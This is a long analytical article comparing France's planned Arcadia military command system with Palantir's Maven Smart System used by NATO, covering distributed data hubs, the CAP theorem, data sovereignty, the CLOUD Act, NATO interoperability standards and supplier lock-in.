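Justel's comparison needs independent confirmation because it concerns a rival's product. In Ruitenberg's article, Palantir and NATO's military headquarters both answer the French criticism that Maven connects poorly with other systems, but neither addresses the remark about a distant central cloud. Justel is therefore the only source on the architecture of MSS NATO.

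What is known about Maven only partly fits his description. Justel himself said that NATO's version has different databases from the American one, and US Central Command feeds its sources into its own copy of MSS, so no single Maven cloud serves every user. Each installation could still be centralised internally, with many headquarters connecting to one place.

France also has a central site, the citadel of Lille, with its own data infrastructure. Legrand expects future dispersed command posts to draw on support from mainland France. If Arcadia follows that pattern, its forward hubs will complement a large fixed site rather than replace it. Arcadia would then differ from Maven in degree, by how much a command post can still do after losing its link home. Public evidence does not establish this for MSS NATO, but a trial could measure it for Arcadia by deliberately cutting the link and timing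 how long staff take to do their work.

Justel's second reason for the French design was that it is easier to implement. That may be true of the first few hubs, since an army can set one up and use it without waiting for a national cloud. It is less plausible for the whole network, which has to cope with hubs losing their connections to each other.

### An old answer or no answer

In the river-crossing example, the logistics post is gone, and jamming now cuts the forward post off from Lille. The forward staff discovers mines at the southern site and moves the crossing north. An officer in Lille planning supporting artillery fire asks the local hub where the crossing will take place.

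Until the link is back, the hub in Lille can either give its stored answer, "south", which is wrong, or refuse to answer. It cannot give the right answer because no message about the change has reached it. It also cannot detect that an update is missing, because it receives nothing from the forward hub whether or not that hub has something urgent to send.

Computer scientists call this the CAP theorem. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a formal version two years later. The letters stand for three properties:

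- Consistency: every answer reflects the latest completed change.
- Availability: every working server answers every request.
- Partition tolerance: the system carries on when messages between its servers get lost.

No system that stores shared data on several servers can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of lost messages all at once. An army cannot rule out lost messages, so when its hubs lose contact with each other, the system has to give up either consistency or availability.

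A majority rule is one common way to protect consistency. With three hubs, any two that can still reach each other may accept changes, but a hub on its own may not. This works well if the corps loses one post or one link. In the example it has lost a post and a link, so the two remaining hubs cannot reach each other and neither has a majority. Under a strict majority rule, both would stop accepting changes during the river crossing.

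Justel's phrase about "the autonomy of what remains" suggests that France prefers availability, meaning that each post keeps working even though some of its data may be out of date. That is probably the right choice for a headquarters under attack, but the hubs have to combine two versions of events when the link returns. The software can easily merge sightings of the enemy by keeping them all with their times. Decisions are harder to merge. If both posts have given a task to the same artillery battery, the software can detect the conflict, but an officer has to settle it.

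The designers can make different choices for different kinds of data. For example, a map could show old positions along with their age, while a request to fire near friendly troops could wait until the hub has confirmed where those troops are. How Arcadia treats such cases matters more to a staff than the number of hubs, but Justel has not discussed it publicly.

### Computing in the field

Hubs must also do their work on the links, machines and electricity that a corps can carry.

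The links between hubs are the tightest limit. An hour of drone video at a modest 5 megabits a second comes to about 2.25 gigabytes, and copying it to one other hub over a shared radio link of 2 megabits a second would take two and a half hours. A hub that received video at that rate all day would never catch up, so the hubs can't copy everything, and somebody has to decide what they copy first. In the river crossing, a short text message about a broken-down convoy should have gone ahead of any video.

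Compression can greatly shorten transmission. Besson and colleagues give an example in which software on a small mobile computer replaces a picture with a map of labelled areas such as road, car or building, reducing the data by a factor of 100. With the same reduction, the hour of video would take 90 seconds to send, but the analyst receiving it would see the label "car" without the pixels needed to check it. The software can also keep the original pixels around objects of interest and compress only the rest. This saves less data and still relies on a program at the sending end to make the initial selection of what is of interest.

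A language model with 24 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 48 gigabytes of memory if each parameter uses two bytes. Engineers can reduce each parameter to half a byte, which brings the total down to 12 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A model ten times as large would still need 120 gigabytes after the same reduction, plus memory for the reports it processes. Justel did not give Berthier's size. The forward post's few armoured vehicles leave little room for racks of servers.

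Electricity is also a constraint. A server that draws two kilowatts continuously uses 48 kilowatt-hours a day, which takes roughly 16 litres of diesel to produce in a field generator. An army corps has enough fuel for this, but the generator also makes heat and noise at a post that needs to stay hidden. Legrand asks for systems that use little bandwidth and energy, because every extra demand adds to the supply burden and affects vehicle design.

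The models also need maintenance, because image-recognition software trained on last year's pictures becomes less accurate as an enemy changes its camouflage and vehicles. Thales's solution is a workshop, in France or with the deployed force, where specialists label new images, then retrain, test and redistribute the model. The company acknowledges that military training data is scarce, since much of it is secret and some equipment exists only in small numbers. It recommends smaller models and simulated data as partial remedies. Each new version has to reach every hub over the same low-bandwidth links, and until it does, two command posts can get different results from the same image.

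For these reasons, the army may end up with a small, fast version of Berthier in the vehicles and a better one in Lille. A forward staff would then lose access to the better version whenever the enemy cut the link to Lille.

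## What France means by a sovereign system

An enemy could cut a French headquarters off from its data. French officials worry that the United States could too if the software came from an American company, which is why Desmeulles's announcement used the word "sovereign."

A sovereign system is one that a state can use, inspect, change and keep running without another state's consent. Very few systems meet that definition in full, and people who use the word often have only part of it in mind. It covers four separate things:

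- Control of the data: no foreign court, government or company can obtain the information without its owner's agreement.
- Freedom to operate: nobody abroad can switch the system off, withhold a function or forbid a particular use.
- Mastery of the software: the state's own people can read the code, check it, repair it and change it.
- An independent supply chain: the chips, cloud services and AI models underneath come from home, or from enough places that no single country can stop them.

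A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An army that runs an American program on a secure server in France may control its data very well but be unable to fix a bug in the program. A program that French engineers wrote can still depend entirely on American chips.

### Mastery of the technology

The clearest official definition of sovereignty in AI comes from Bertrand Rondepierre, the director of AMIAD, in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' interview *Bertrand Rondepierre*. He said it "means mastering the technologies", through people inside the ministry who know how to develop them. He thought it unrealistic to want to produce everything in France. His test was whether the ministry's own people could do the work if France one day lost access to a technology.

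He told deputies much the same in January 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He said that sovereignty required an in-house capability, notably for AI connected with nuclear deterrence, and that the ministry had outsourced such skills in recent decades. AMIAD then had 105 people and planned to reach 300 by 2026, three quarters of them in technical jobs. A team of that size can test and adapt a command system, but it probably could not write a new one quickly if a main supplier withdrew.

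In *Intelligence artificielle*, a statement from June 2026, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces said that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems, and must control the dependencies it agrees to. This standard is lenient, because France could buy every chip from the United States and still meet it, provided that it did so knowingly. The policy makes sense, since no European company makes the most advanced AI chips, but it is hard to see what would count as failing to meet it.

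Politicians have set a stricter standard. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said in June that France "cannot accept new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere" (Euronews, 2026). An amendment in the Assemblée nationale called for the armed forces to favour "national or European" solutions that guarantee mastery of data, infrastructure and algorithms. That wording would allow a Danish program to count as sovereign for France but might exclude a French program that runs on American chips.

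### The argument against depending on Maven

Put together from what Justel, Lecornu and others have said, the French argument has four premises:

1. Command data is vital to national security.
2. An American supplier exposes that data to American law, and exposes its user to a cut-off.
3. NATO's Maven is not the version that the Americans use, and it performs worse.
4. A national system removes these risks.

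Few people dispute that the data matters. A corps's digital map shows where its units are, what they are about to do and how much ammunition they have left. According to Boursorama, the chief of the defence staff said in October that the ability to master data would be central to sovereignty, and that France could not rely on China or the United States for it.

Arcadia cannot end France's dependence on Palantir through NATO, though, while the alliance keeps Maven. In a NATO war, the French corps would have to send much of this data to the alliance's command, which uses Maven. Deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise made the point in another amendment in the Assemblée nationale. They counted two French dependencies on Palantir, one through NATO's Maven and one through the domestic intelligence service. Arcadia can protect what France does not share with its allies, such as some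 of its intelligence and plans for operations it runs alone.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The American law that Europeans usually have in mind is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. The Justice Department had been fighting Microsoft in court over emails on a server in Ireland, where Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not apply, and the Act settled the matter in the government's favour. A provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid order must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is, so storing data in France does not in itself protect it. A European company that does enough business in the United States can also come under US jurisdiction.

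In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

The act also has limits, and they matter a great deal for a military system:

- It applies to companies that provide communications or remote storage and processing. A firm that only licenses a program, which the customer runs on its own machines, may fall outside it.
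- A provider has to produce only what it holds or can get at.
- The act creates no duty to decrypt. If only the customer has the key, the provider can hand over nothing readable.
- It serves criminal investigations. To obtain the content of messages, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge.
- It gives nobody the power to switch a system off.

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used Palantir's software since 2016. Palantir has responded to French worries about data by saying that the DGSI's data stays in France under the agency's control, and the French authorities say the same, according to Particle.news' *Palantir Wins Three-Year Renewal With France's Domestic Intelligence Agency*. Palantir also said in December 2025 that the French authorities strictly limited its role, Theatrum Belli reported.

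The agency's control over the data protects it fairly well from the CLOUD Act, though the data's location does not. If Palantir's staff cannot copy the data, Palantir has nothing to give a prosecutor. But the contract also covers integration, support and help with operations, and people who do that work tend to need some access. Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber defence, objected to this kind of access. Rommen quotes him as saying it was "simply inconceivable" at the moment to let industry staff into the national database.

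American prosecutors are unlikely to want a French corps's battle plan. Intelligence agencies are more likely to, but they have other legal powers, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and can also spy without a supplier's help. A French system would prevent access through an American supplier but would still be a target for other kinds of spying. The CLOUD Act is therefore a real but fairly weak reason to avoid Maven. Its strength depends on who runs NATO's servers and what Palantir's engineers can access on them.

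### The risk of a cut-off

The stronger worry is that Washington could stop the service. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to restrict foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Grosswald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* notes that the order affected far more than its intended target. About a week later, Lecornu said France could not depend on the goodwill of partners capable of "turning off the tap". The example is also relevant to combat systems, because Anthropic's Claude has been the language model inside the American Maven.

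The United States stopped sharing wartime intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 to put pressure on the Ukrainian government.

How soon a cut-off causes problems depends on what the supplier provides and where it runs. A language model on the supplier's own computers can stop within minutes. A program on the customer's servers usually keeps working, unless its licence needs regular renewal from outside, but it gets no more repairs or updates. Developers revised the American Maven every three months in its early exercises, so a copy without updates could soon fall behind. Chips already installed in French servers should run for years, but replacing them would be difficult. It is therefore more useful to ask how long France could carry on without a supplier than whether it depends on one.

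The United States is unlikely to cut off NATO's Maven completely during a NATO war. American officers use the system too, and an American colonel, Arnel David, directs the task force that runs the project at NATO's military headquarters. A cut-off would also take the system away from a command led by an American general. The United States might more easily delay a new function or withhold some of the data. A full refusal is most likely in an operation that France undertook without NATO and against American wishes. France could not count on NATO's Maven for such an operation in any case, and would need either its own licence from Palantir or its own system.

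### Is NATO's Maven a lesser version?

Justel told reporters in June that the NATO system has different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". UNDEF's copy of the article on his briefing includes no measurements to support this and no response to it from Palantir or NATO.

The American and NATO versions of Maven naturally have different databases, because the United States fills its own with intelligence that it does not share with every ally. It would withhold that intelligence whatever software NATO used, and Arcadia would not have it either. Justel compared the two versions of Maven, but the relevant comparison for France is between NATO's version and Arcadia. NATO's version could be clearly worse than the American one and still be better than anything France can field in 2027.

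His remark is more convincing as a point about mastery. A customer who cannot inspect the software struggles to find out what the supplier left out, and cannot restore it.

### Asgard, a sovereign computer with American chips

The premise that a national system removes the risks is the easiest to test, because France already has several systems it calls sovereign. The best known is Asgard, the armed forces' classified supercomputer for AI. The first letters of its name stand for *architecture souveraine* (sovereign architecture).

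Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced the plan in June 2024. Ruitenberg (2024), in *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*, reported that other ministries would get computing time and that French defence firms could run their AI on the supercomputer in a protected environment. Lecornu said it was unthinkable to run AI on potentially classified material in a network that was not completely secure. The machine is at Mont-Valérien, just west of Paris, and has been working since September 2025.

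The American company Hewlett-Packard designed it, and its processors come from Nvidia, which is also American. The French telecoms company Orange manages the software layer, and France has full control of the operation, according to RSIS.

Asgard does very well on control of the data, which was the main reason for building it. The ministry no longer has to choose between leaving secret data unused and sending it to someone else's computers. Asgard also does well on freedom to operate, at least from day to day. It fails outright on the supply chain, as the ministry admits. The official response is to apply strict security rules to foreign suppliers now and to help build a European hardware industry in the long run.

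If America banned chip exports to France, Asgard would keep running, and so would the models it has already trained. But the next machine would be very hard to build, and French military AI would slowly fall behind. RSIS calls the French position "bounded sovereignty" and expects operational autonomy for the armed forces but no general technological independence. That seems right, and it probably applies to Arcadia too. Its hubs need processors that can run AI models, and these will very likely come from Nvidia or another foreign company.

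### Mistral AI and its investors

Mistral AI, which works with the armed forces under a three-year framework agreement, is a French company with substantial foreign investment. Rondepierre told deputies that its attraction lay in its "French roots" and its international reputation. American venture funds, including Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, financed much of its early growth. The American companies Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested, and in September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, took a stake of about 11%. Mistral also depends on Nvidia's hardware. In June 2025 it announced a computing centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

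A minority investor in Mistral has no right to read a customer's data, and the French government can block foreign takeovers of companies in sensitive fields. Under the CLOUD Act, Mistral's business in the United States may matter more than its shareholders, because it could give an American court jurisdiction over the company.

How sovereign the system is depends largely on where the model runs. If the army has a copy on its own servers, it can keep using the model even if the supplier is sold or goes bankrupt, or if France has a dispute with Washington. If the army uses the model through Mistral's servers, French ownership helps, but the army still relies on another organisation's machines. An American or Chinese model that an army can download and keep would also continue to work after such events. The maker's nationality then matters mainly for trust, since a buyer can't easily check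 what the maker trained the model to do, and for who will improve it later.

### How French intelligence tried to leave Palantir

The DGSI's experience with Palantir shows that replacing a foreign supplier can take years. The agency renewed its Palantir contract in 2019 and again in 2022, the year the state opened a competition for a French tool that could process many kinds of data. The candidates included ChapsVision and Athea, the joint venture behind Artemis.IA, on which Arcadia builds. By late 2025 none of them had an operational product, according to The Next Web's *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* (2026). In December 2025 the DGSI renewed its Palantir contract until 2028.

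Six months later, on 16 June 2026, Lecornu announced that ChapsVision's platform ArgonOS would replace Palantir's tools. Palantir replied that its contract "remains fully in force". The company said it had learned of the decision from the public announcement, according to AI Brief's *Palantir pushes back after France names DGSI replacement* (2026), which summarises reporting by Le Monde. SOFX reports that the prime minister's office then said Palantir's tools would stay until ArgonOS was in place, which would take one to three years, and that the December renewal had been a "temporary solution" from the start.

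If the office is right, the handover will end between mid-2027 and mid-2029, five to seven years after the competition opened. France may well have controlled its data throughout, as both sides say. But it was not free to leave, because nothing French could do the job, and neither a law nor a clause about storage would have changed that.

The episode also gives some support to the French strategy, since a French product did eventually arrive and other customers want it. ArgonOS is due to equip a large part of the French administration, according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026), and Germany's domestic intelligence service has also chosen ChapsVision over Palantir. But the DGSI does not yet rely on ArgonOS alone, and until it does, nobody will know how well the software does the agency's work.

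### The June 2026 decision on defence AI

Three days after Lecornu's announcement, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest" of France as she opened AMIAD's new building at Bruz, in Brittany. She said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, and would shorten some purchases from months to weeks and bring in start-ups faster. AMIAD is responsible for turning the decision into practical purchasing tools.

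The phrase comes from European law. Under Directive 2009/81/EC, EU governments normally have to open large defence contracts to competition from across the Union, but Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows exceptions. A state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect the essential interests of its security that are connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. The ministry said only that it would use exceptional procedures "in accordance with" European law, but its wording suggests that it meant this article.

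Vautrin's declaration does not settle the legality of any single contract. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly, and a government that relies on it must show why it was necessary in that case. In 2012, in a dispute over Finnish military test equipment, the court ruled that a product that also has civilian uses qualifies only if its maker designed or substantially modified it specifically for military purposes.

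It can be hard to tell which AI systems count as defence AI. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow "the use or suppression of force". Software that finds tanks in drone footage and passes them to the artillery clearly fits. Berthier, which summarises reports and helps draft plans, is a less clear case, though being part of a command system is a reason to include it. GenIAI, the ministry's tool for translation and office work, almost certainly does not fit.

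In practice, France was unlikely to be stopped. Santopinto (2026), in *Vers la réforme de la directive 2009/81/CE sur les marchés publics*, quotes an estimate by Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, that governments still make about 80% of their defence purchases without an open competition. Santopinto thinks the real share may be slightly lower. He adds that the European Commission has opened only a few cases against governments it suspected of breaking the rules, and has never completed one.

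The decision may change how French officials behave more than it changes the law they work under. At the hearing in January 2025, Jean-Michel Jacques, the chairman of the defence committee, warned Rondepierre that many people he dealt with would refuse to take risks and cite their personal criminal liability, which Jacques thought was often a false excuse. Still, French officials can be prosecuted for breaking the rules on public contracts, and one who wants to buy from a start-up within three weeks can now point to a minister's decision.

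The designation doesn't ban Palantir or address where chips come from. It offers a faster route to a contract, but the ministry could still pick a supplier that keeps its code closed. France would then have a French system without the mastery that Rondepierre describes.

### The case against a national system

Cost is the most obvious objection. In 2024 France set aside about €2 billion for all its defence AI up to 2030. The Pentagon has asked for about as much for Maven and one related platform in 2027 alone. France does not need to match that, because it has one corps to equip and can reuse work from Artemis. But it still has to pay the fixed costs of a command system, such as security testing and connections to dozens of sensors, and spread them over far fewer users.

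Delay may be the more serious objection. NATO staff began training on Maven in August 2025, while Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027. The ministry wants to be ready for a major war by 2030, so a two-year delay would use up most of the time in between. Artemis's record is not reassuring, since thewaldbrief reports that it has had years of delays and political embarrassment.

The same newsletter quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, who told Politico in May that there was "no alternative to Palantir for Europe". Vandier is French, so national rivalry does not explain his view, but he has a stake in the system NATO chose because he heads the command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. The gap could also widen, because Maven has many more users who can find faults for Palantir to fix.

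Other European governments also object that a French system would be foreign to them. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that internal German notes describe a fear of replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. German officials wrote that working with Arcadia must not undermine Germany's own sovereign platform. If every large country reasons this way, Europe will pay several times for similar software. To avoid that, France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to examine a shared "European sovereign digital backbone", starting from Arcadia and comparable German products. A shared system would cost each of them less, but France would then need Germany's agreement to change it.

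A rough calculation shows that the disagreement between supporters and critics of Arcadia is really about how likely a wartime cut-off from Maven is. Suppose that Arcadia turns out 80% as useful to a staff as Maven, and that Maven becomes useless after a cut-off. Leaving costs aside, France should prefer Arcadia only if it puts the chance of a cut-off during a war above 20%. If a frozen copy of Maven kept half its value, the chance would have to be above 40%. Those figures are high for a war that France fights alongside the United States, but not for an operation that Washington opposes, and in that case France might never get Maven in the first place.

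A country can also use one system while it builds the other, so the choice is less stark than the calculation implies. The Dutch government calls this a two-track policy, and its state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, wants a full alternative to Palantir within two years. France is doing something similar, since its officers in NATO headquarters can use Maven until Arcadia is ready. The risk is that the temporary arrangement lasts. The DGSI signed its first contract with Palantir in 2016 and still uses its software.

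## Working with NATO and allied systems

The corps that Desmeulles led in Orion 26 had divisions from five countries, and in a real war it would report to a NATO headquarters that uses Maven. Arcadia therefore has to exchange data with software that France does not control.

Interoperability is the ability of forces with different equipment to work together. It has roughly three levels:

1. The systems exchange messages. A French server sends a file, and an allied server can receive and open it.
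2. The data means the same thing at both ends. "Probable" expresses the same degree of confidence, and "14.05" is the same moment.
3. The staffs follow common procedures. They agree on who confirms a report, who may strike the target and who needs to hear about it afterwards.

A failure at the second level can be hard to notice. Suppose Arcadia records times in universal time but an allied program in Poland reads them as local summer time. A fresh sighting would look two hours old, and the allied staff may well ignore it, even though the message arrived intact. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which develops the alliance's future forces, holds that systems are not truly interoperable until the receiver can "understand, trust, and act upon" the information. NATO's communications agency, NCIA (2026), also includes training and operational practice in its definition of interoperability.

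### How Federated Mission Networking works

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's attempt to solve these compatibility problems before an operation starts. Countries keep their own command systems, build them to common specifications and connect them for a mission. The idea came from Afghanistan, where the allies struggled to connect their networks, as Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke recalls in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Lubecke is the AI chief of Task Force Maven, the NATO team that runs the alliance's version of the software.

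A common specification saves a lot of work. If each of the 32 allies had one command system and connected it directly to all the others, they would need 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 interfaces, and a change to one system could break 31 of them. With a shared standard, each country builds one interface, or 32 in total. A shared platform reduces the number in the same way, because each country connects only to the platform. FMN and Maven therefore differ mainly in how they link allied systems, since FMN uses a specification agreed among allies and Maven is a company's product.

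NATO issues the specifications in successive versions called spirals. Spiral 4 applies to missions between 2025 and 2027, according to Quwa's *HAVELSAN Clears NATO FMN Spiral 4 Interoperability Tests at CWIX 2026* (2026). The article also reports that four new products from the Turkish company Havelsan passed their tests at NATO's annual interoperability exercise in June, and only then entered the certification process. Quwa nonetheless calls them "certified" in places, and people often confuse passing the tests with being certified.

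Spiral 5 adds functions such as searching several allies' information stores at once and checking that a document is authentic. NATO has trouble keeping up with its own standard. NCIA's *DCIS FMN Spiral-4 and Spiral 5 Compliancy* (2025) asked industry how to upgrade the alliance's deployable communication systems to Spiral 5, and listed non-compliance with FMN as a shortfall that reduces NATO's ability to command the forces assigned to it.

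France must also build to standards that keep changing. Arcadia will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest, Lausson reported, just as the period that Spiral 4 covers ends. Justel did not say which spiral the army is building to. If it is Spiral 4, Arcadia will need an upgrade almost as soon as it enters service.

### One enemy position, from a French hub to Maven

In a hypothetical case, a French corps reports an enemy rocket launcher to the joint headquarters at Brunssum, in the Netherlands. NATO has already installed Maven there, according to Janes (2026).

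1. At 14.05 a French drone films the launcher in a wood. An officer confirms the detection, and the nearest data hub stores a record with the position, time, source, degree of confidence and a unique identifier.
2. The officer decides what the allies may see. France will share the position but not the video, which would reveal how good the camera is. Software attaches a label to each item that gives its classification and who may read it.
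3. Arcadia converts the record from its internal format to the one in the FMN specification.
4. A gateway between the French network and the mission network reads the labels. It lets the position through and holds back the video.
5. Maven matches each part of the report to its own categories and puts the launcher on the map in Brunssum.
6. An officer there decides whether to trust the report and checks whose area the launcher is in. It is in the French corps's area, so the corps handles the strike.
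7. At 14.40 the launcher drives off. Arcadia sends the new position with the same identifier. Without the identifier, Maven might show two launchers.

The labels in step 2 can limit how data is used as well as protect secrets. In Lubecke's example, a country supplies a commercial satellite image and marks it "not for targeting". Maven can then keep the image out of its targeting process, so a tired officer cannot use it there by mistake.

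The report may also pass through more systems than the example shows. NATO has a separate command system for land forces, the Danish program SitaWare, which reached initial operating capability in June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025). France has reportedly bought SitaWare too, so the two sides might be able to exchange basic reports without Arcadia. But each extra conversion could lose some of a report's meaning. If each of four conversions preserved the meaning 98% of the time, only about 92% of reports would arrive intact.

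A report can also return to the system that sent it. Suppose Brunssum forwards the launcher's position to a Polish division, whose system drops the French identifier and sends the report on to the French corps. Arcadia now appears to have two sources. If the launcher was as likely to be there as not, and a sighting is four times as likely when it is there as when it isn't, one report makes the probability 80%. A second, independent report would raise it to 94%. But the second report is a copy of the first, so the probability is still 80%, and without the identifier the staff would be too confident.

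### The dispute over standards

Justel told reporters in June that the army had designed Arcadia to comply with FMN, and that Maven had not integrated the FMN requirements. He said several NATO countries had raised questions about working with the Palantir system. Palantir told Ruitenberg in reply that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that it was working with NATO towards official certification. It also said it had proved compliance with two NATO data-security standards, which it called "key building blocks" of FMN. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters, said that Maven was compatible and that nations were free to choose their systems.

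These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Complying with principles is a weaker claim than meeting a specification, and the company was still working towards a certificate. Justel's description of how the army had designed Arcadia does not show that the system is certified either.

The two standards are very probably STANAG 4774 and 4778. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Colonel Arnel David, the director of Task Force Maven, named that pair the same month. STANAG 4774 sets the format of security labels like those in the launcher example, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to bind a label to the data. Allies could hardly share secret data automatically without these standards. But they cover only part of the problem, since FMN also deals with networks, directories, messaging and encryption.

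David's better evidence for Maven is that his team connected 15 systems to it in under a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Those connections show that Maven exchanges data in practice, whatever its formal status. They are weaker evidence that it could connect to a new system such as Arcadia, because a connector built for one program may not fit another.

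Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Four days later, NCIA confirmed that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements in a letter to Ludovic Pinon de Quincy, a French general who was vice chief of staff at NATO's military headquarters. NATO's security board separately cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from 30 November, mentions only an initial operating capability, but NATO's announcement is the better source for the status of its own system.

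The first milestone means that NATO received what it had ordered, and the second that the system is secure enough for secret data. Neither is an FMN certificate. The June announcement does not mention FMN, and in AFCEA's later interview with David and Lubecke, the task force was "still pursuing" NATO's standards. Justel was therefore probably right about the system's formal FMN status, at least that summer, but he has not shown that it causes allies much trouble in practice.

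Lubecke answers that FMN has spent a decade making "incremental, really hard progress", while his team reaches its goals in days or weeks. The state of NATO's own deployable equipment lends his argument some support. But eight people improving one platform have an easier job than 32 governments agreeing on a specification, and their agreement would still hold if NATO changed supplier.

The task force also rejects the French argument about sovereignty. David says that NATO owns the data, the servers and the data centres, and controls every software update. Fiona Bradley, a Palantir strategist, adds that NATO personnel operate the system. If so, American prosecutors could obtain little under the CLOUD Act, but NATO still depends on Palantir to write the updates.

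### What the allies are choosing

Every ally will encounter Maven at NATO's headquarters, whatever system it buys for itself. The joint command at Norfolk, in the United States, was due to receive the software in spring 2026. NRDC-ITA (2026) reported that staff of the Italian-based corps then leading NATO's reaction force finished a course on it in January. The alliance's version has more than 10,000 users, and all 32 member countries have access. NATO DIANA (2026), the alliance's technology accelerator, has chosen ten companies from 425 applications for a programme that builds on Maven.

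National purchases are more varied. The positions below come from Rommen, TNW and Ruitenberg, and for Poland from Udinmwen.

| Country | Palantir | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | $300 million contract covering every branch of the forces | No replacement reported |
| Netherlands | Wants to reduce its dependence | Full alternative due by mid-2028 |
| Denmark | Has a seven-year deal | Reportedly looking for a local replacement |
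| Germany | Has ruled out American contractors, Palantir included, for a military database | Building its own data platform, and examining Arcadia with France |
| United Kingdom | Discussing how to connect its own system to Maven | Developing a system similar to Arcadia |

Rommen does not say whether the Danish deal is military. The information on Britain comes from French officers, who have a rival system to promote. Colonel Frédéric Vola, who heads the French Army staff's planning and capability office, said the British had a well-established concept but did not yet have "all the technological building blocks". None of these countries has announced that it will stop using Maven inside NATO.

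Justel said that several countries were interested in Arcadia, as was NATO after some demonstrations, but he did not name the countries. According to him, European partners say they took Maven because they had no choice and would switch if Europe built an alternative. This is evidence of discontent with Palantir, but it is rather weak evidence of demand for Arcadia, because the promise is conditional and comes from unnamed officials through the army that wants them to adopt its system.

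Germany is the only country publicly linked to Arcadia by name, through the July agreement on a shared digital backbone, but it has not agreed to buy the system. The internal German notes that warn against depending on France also acknowledge, according to TNW, that Germany will have to share information with Arcadia so that a later German system can work with it.

The timetable also makes Arcadia hard to sell. If it enters French service at the very end of 2027, the Dutch would have about six months before their own deadline to buy it, install it and train staff. Maven is also becoming somewhat more European. NATO's version can run models from Mistral AI, one of the companies working on Arcadia, and David's team has connected tools from French, German, Finnish and British firms. A government that mainly wants European AI, and cares less about who owns the platform, can already get some of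 it through Maven.

### One platform or several

NATO does not insist on a single system. Samantha Paarlberg, head of digital transformation at NATO Allied Command Transformation, describes the alliance as a "federated system of sovereign actors" in the command's *NATO Transformation Champions Align Efforts to Accelerate Digital Transformation* (2026). The command and the member countries are planning an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem.

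A single platform would still have advantages. Reports would need fewer conversions, and an officer posted from one headquarters to another would already know the software. Lubecke compares the situation with the years between the two world wars. He says tanks and aircraft improved in that period, but the decisive change was radio, which let them work together.

Several systems, on the other hand, are less likely to fail together, for the same reason that data hubs are safer when they run different software. Officers can also use one system to check another. If French software labels an object a tank and Maven labels it a lorry, an officer knows to look at the picture. This works only if the shared map shows both labels. Otherwise, the allies pay for two systems but officers can't see where they disagree.

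Using one platform would not give all the allies the same picture of the battlefield, because Maven enforces the conditions that countries attach to their intelligence. Much of the difference in what they see comes from policy, which shared software would not change.

France may face a harder problem inside its own corps. With the divisions of Orion 26, Desmeulles could soon have a Polish headquarters using Palantir's software and a British one using a national system, both under a French command post running Arcadia. If the three systems don't connect properly, each division usually sends liaison officers with their own terminals, who read positions off one screen and type them into another. The small forward command post has little room for these officers, and Maven and Arcadia are supposed to end this kind of copying.

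## An open system: suppliers, contracts and money

Arcadia has to connect the products of competing companies as well as the armies of different countries. General Justel wants any manufacturer to be able to connect its products to the system without owning the data.

Engineers call this an open architecture. It requires:

- Published interfaces. An interface is the set of rules by which two programs exchange data, such as what format a position comes in and how to ask for it. A company that has the rules can build a product that fits without asking a competitor for help.
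- Replaceable parts. The army can remove one firm's image-recognition software and install another's without rebuilding the map or the planning tools.
- Data that belongs to the state, in a form that other programs can read.

Companies can meet all of these conditions and still keep their code secret. The conditions fall short of the mastery that AMIAD's director wants, but they offer some protection, because an army can discard a program it can't repair.

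### The price of leaving

An open architecture should prevent vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much, even though another product is better or cheaper.

Suppose the army pays for image-recognition software that it will use for five more years. A rival offers software of the same quality for €7 million a year, but switching would cost €20 million because the army would have to move its data, retrain its staff and reconnect its systems. Spread over five years, that is €4 million a year, so the current supplier can charge up to €11 million a year before the army would save money by switching. In general, the limit is p + S/n, where p is the rival's yearly price, S the cost of switching and n the number of years left. If open interfaces cut the cost of switching to €5 million, the limit falls to €8 million. The army then saves up to €3 million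 a year even if it never changes supplier.

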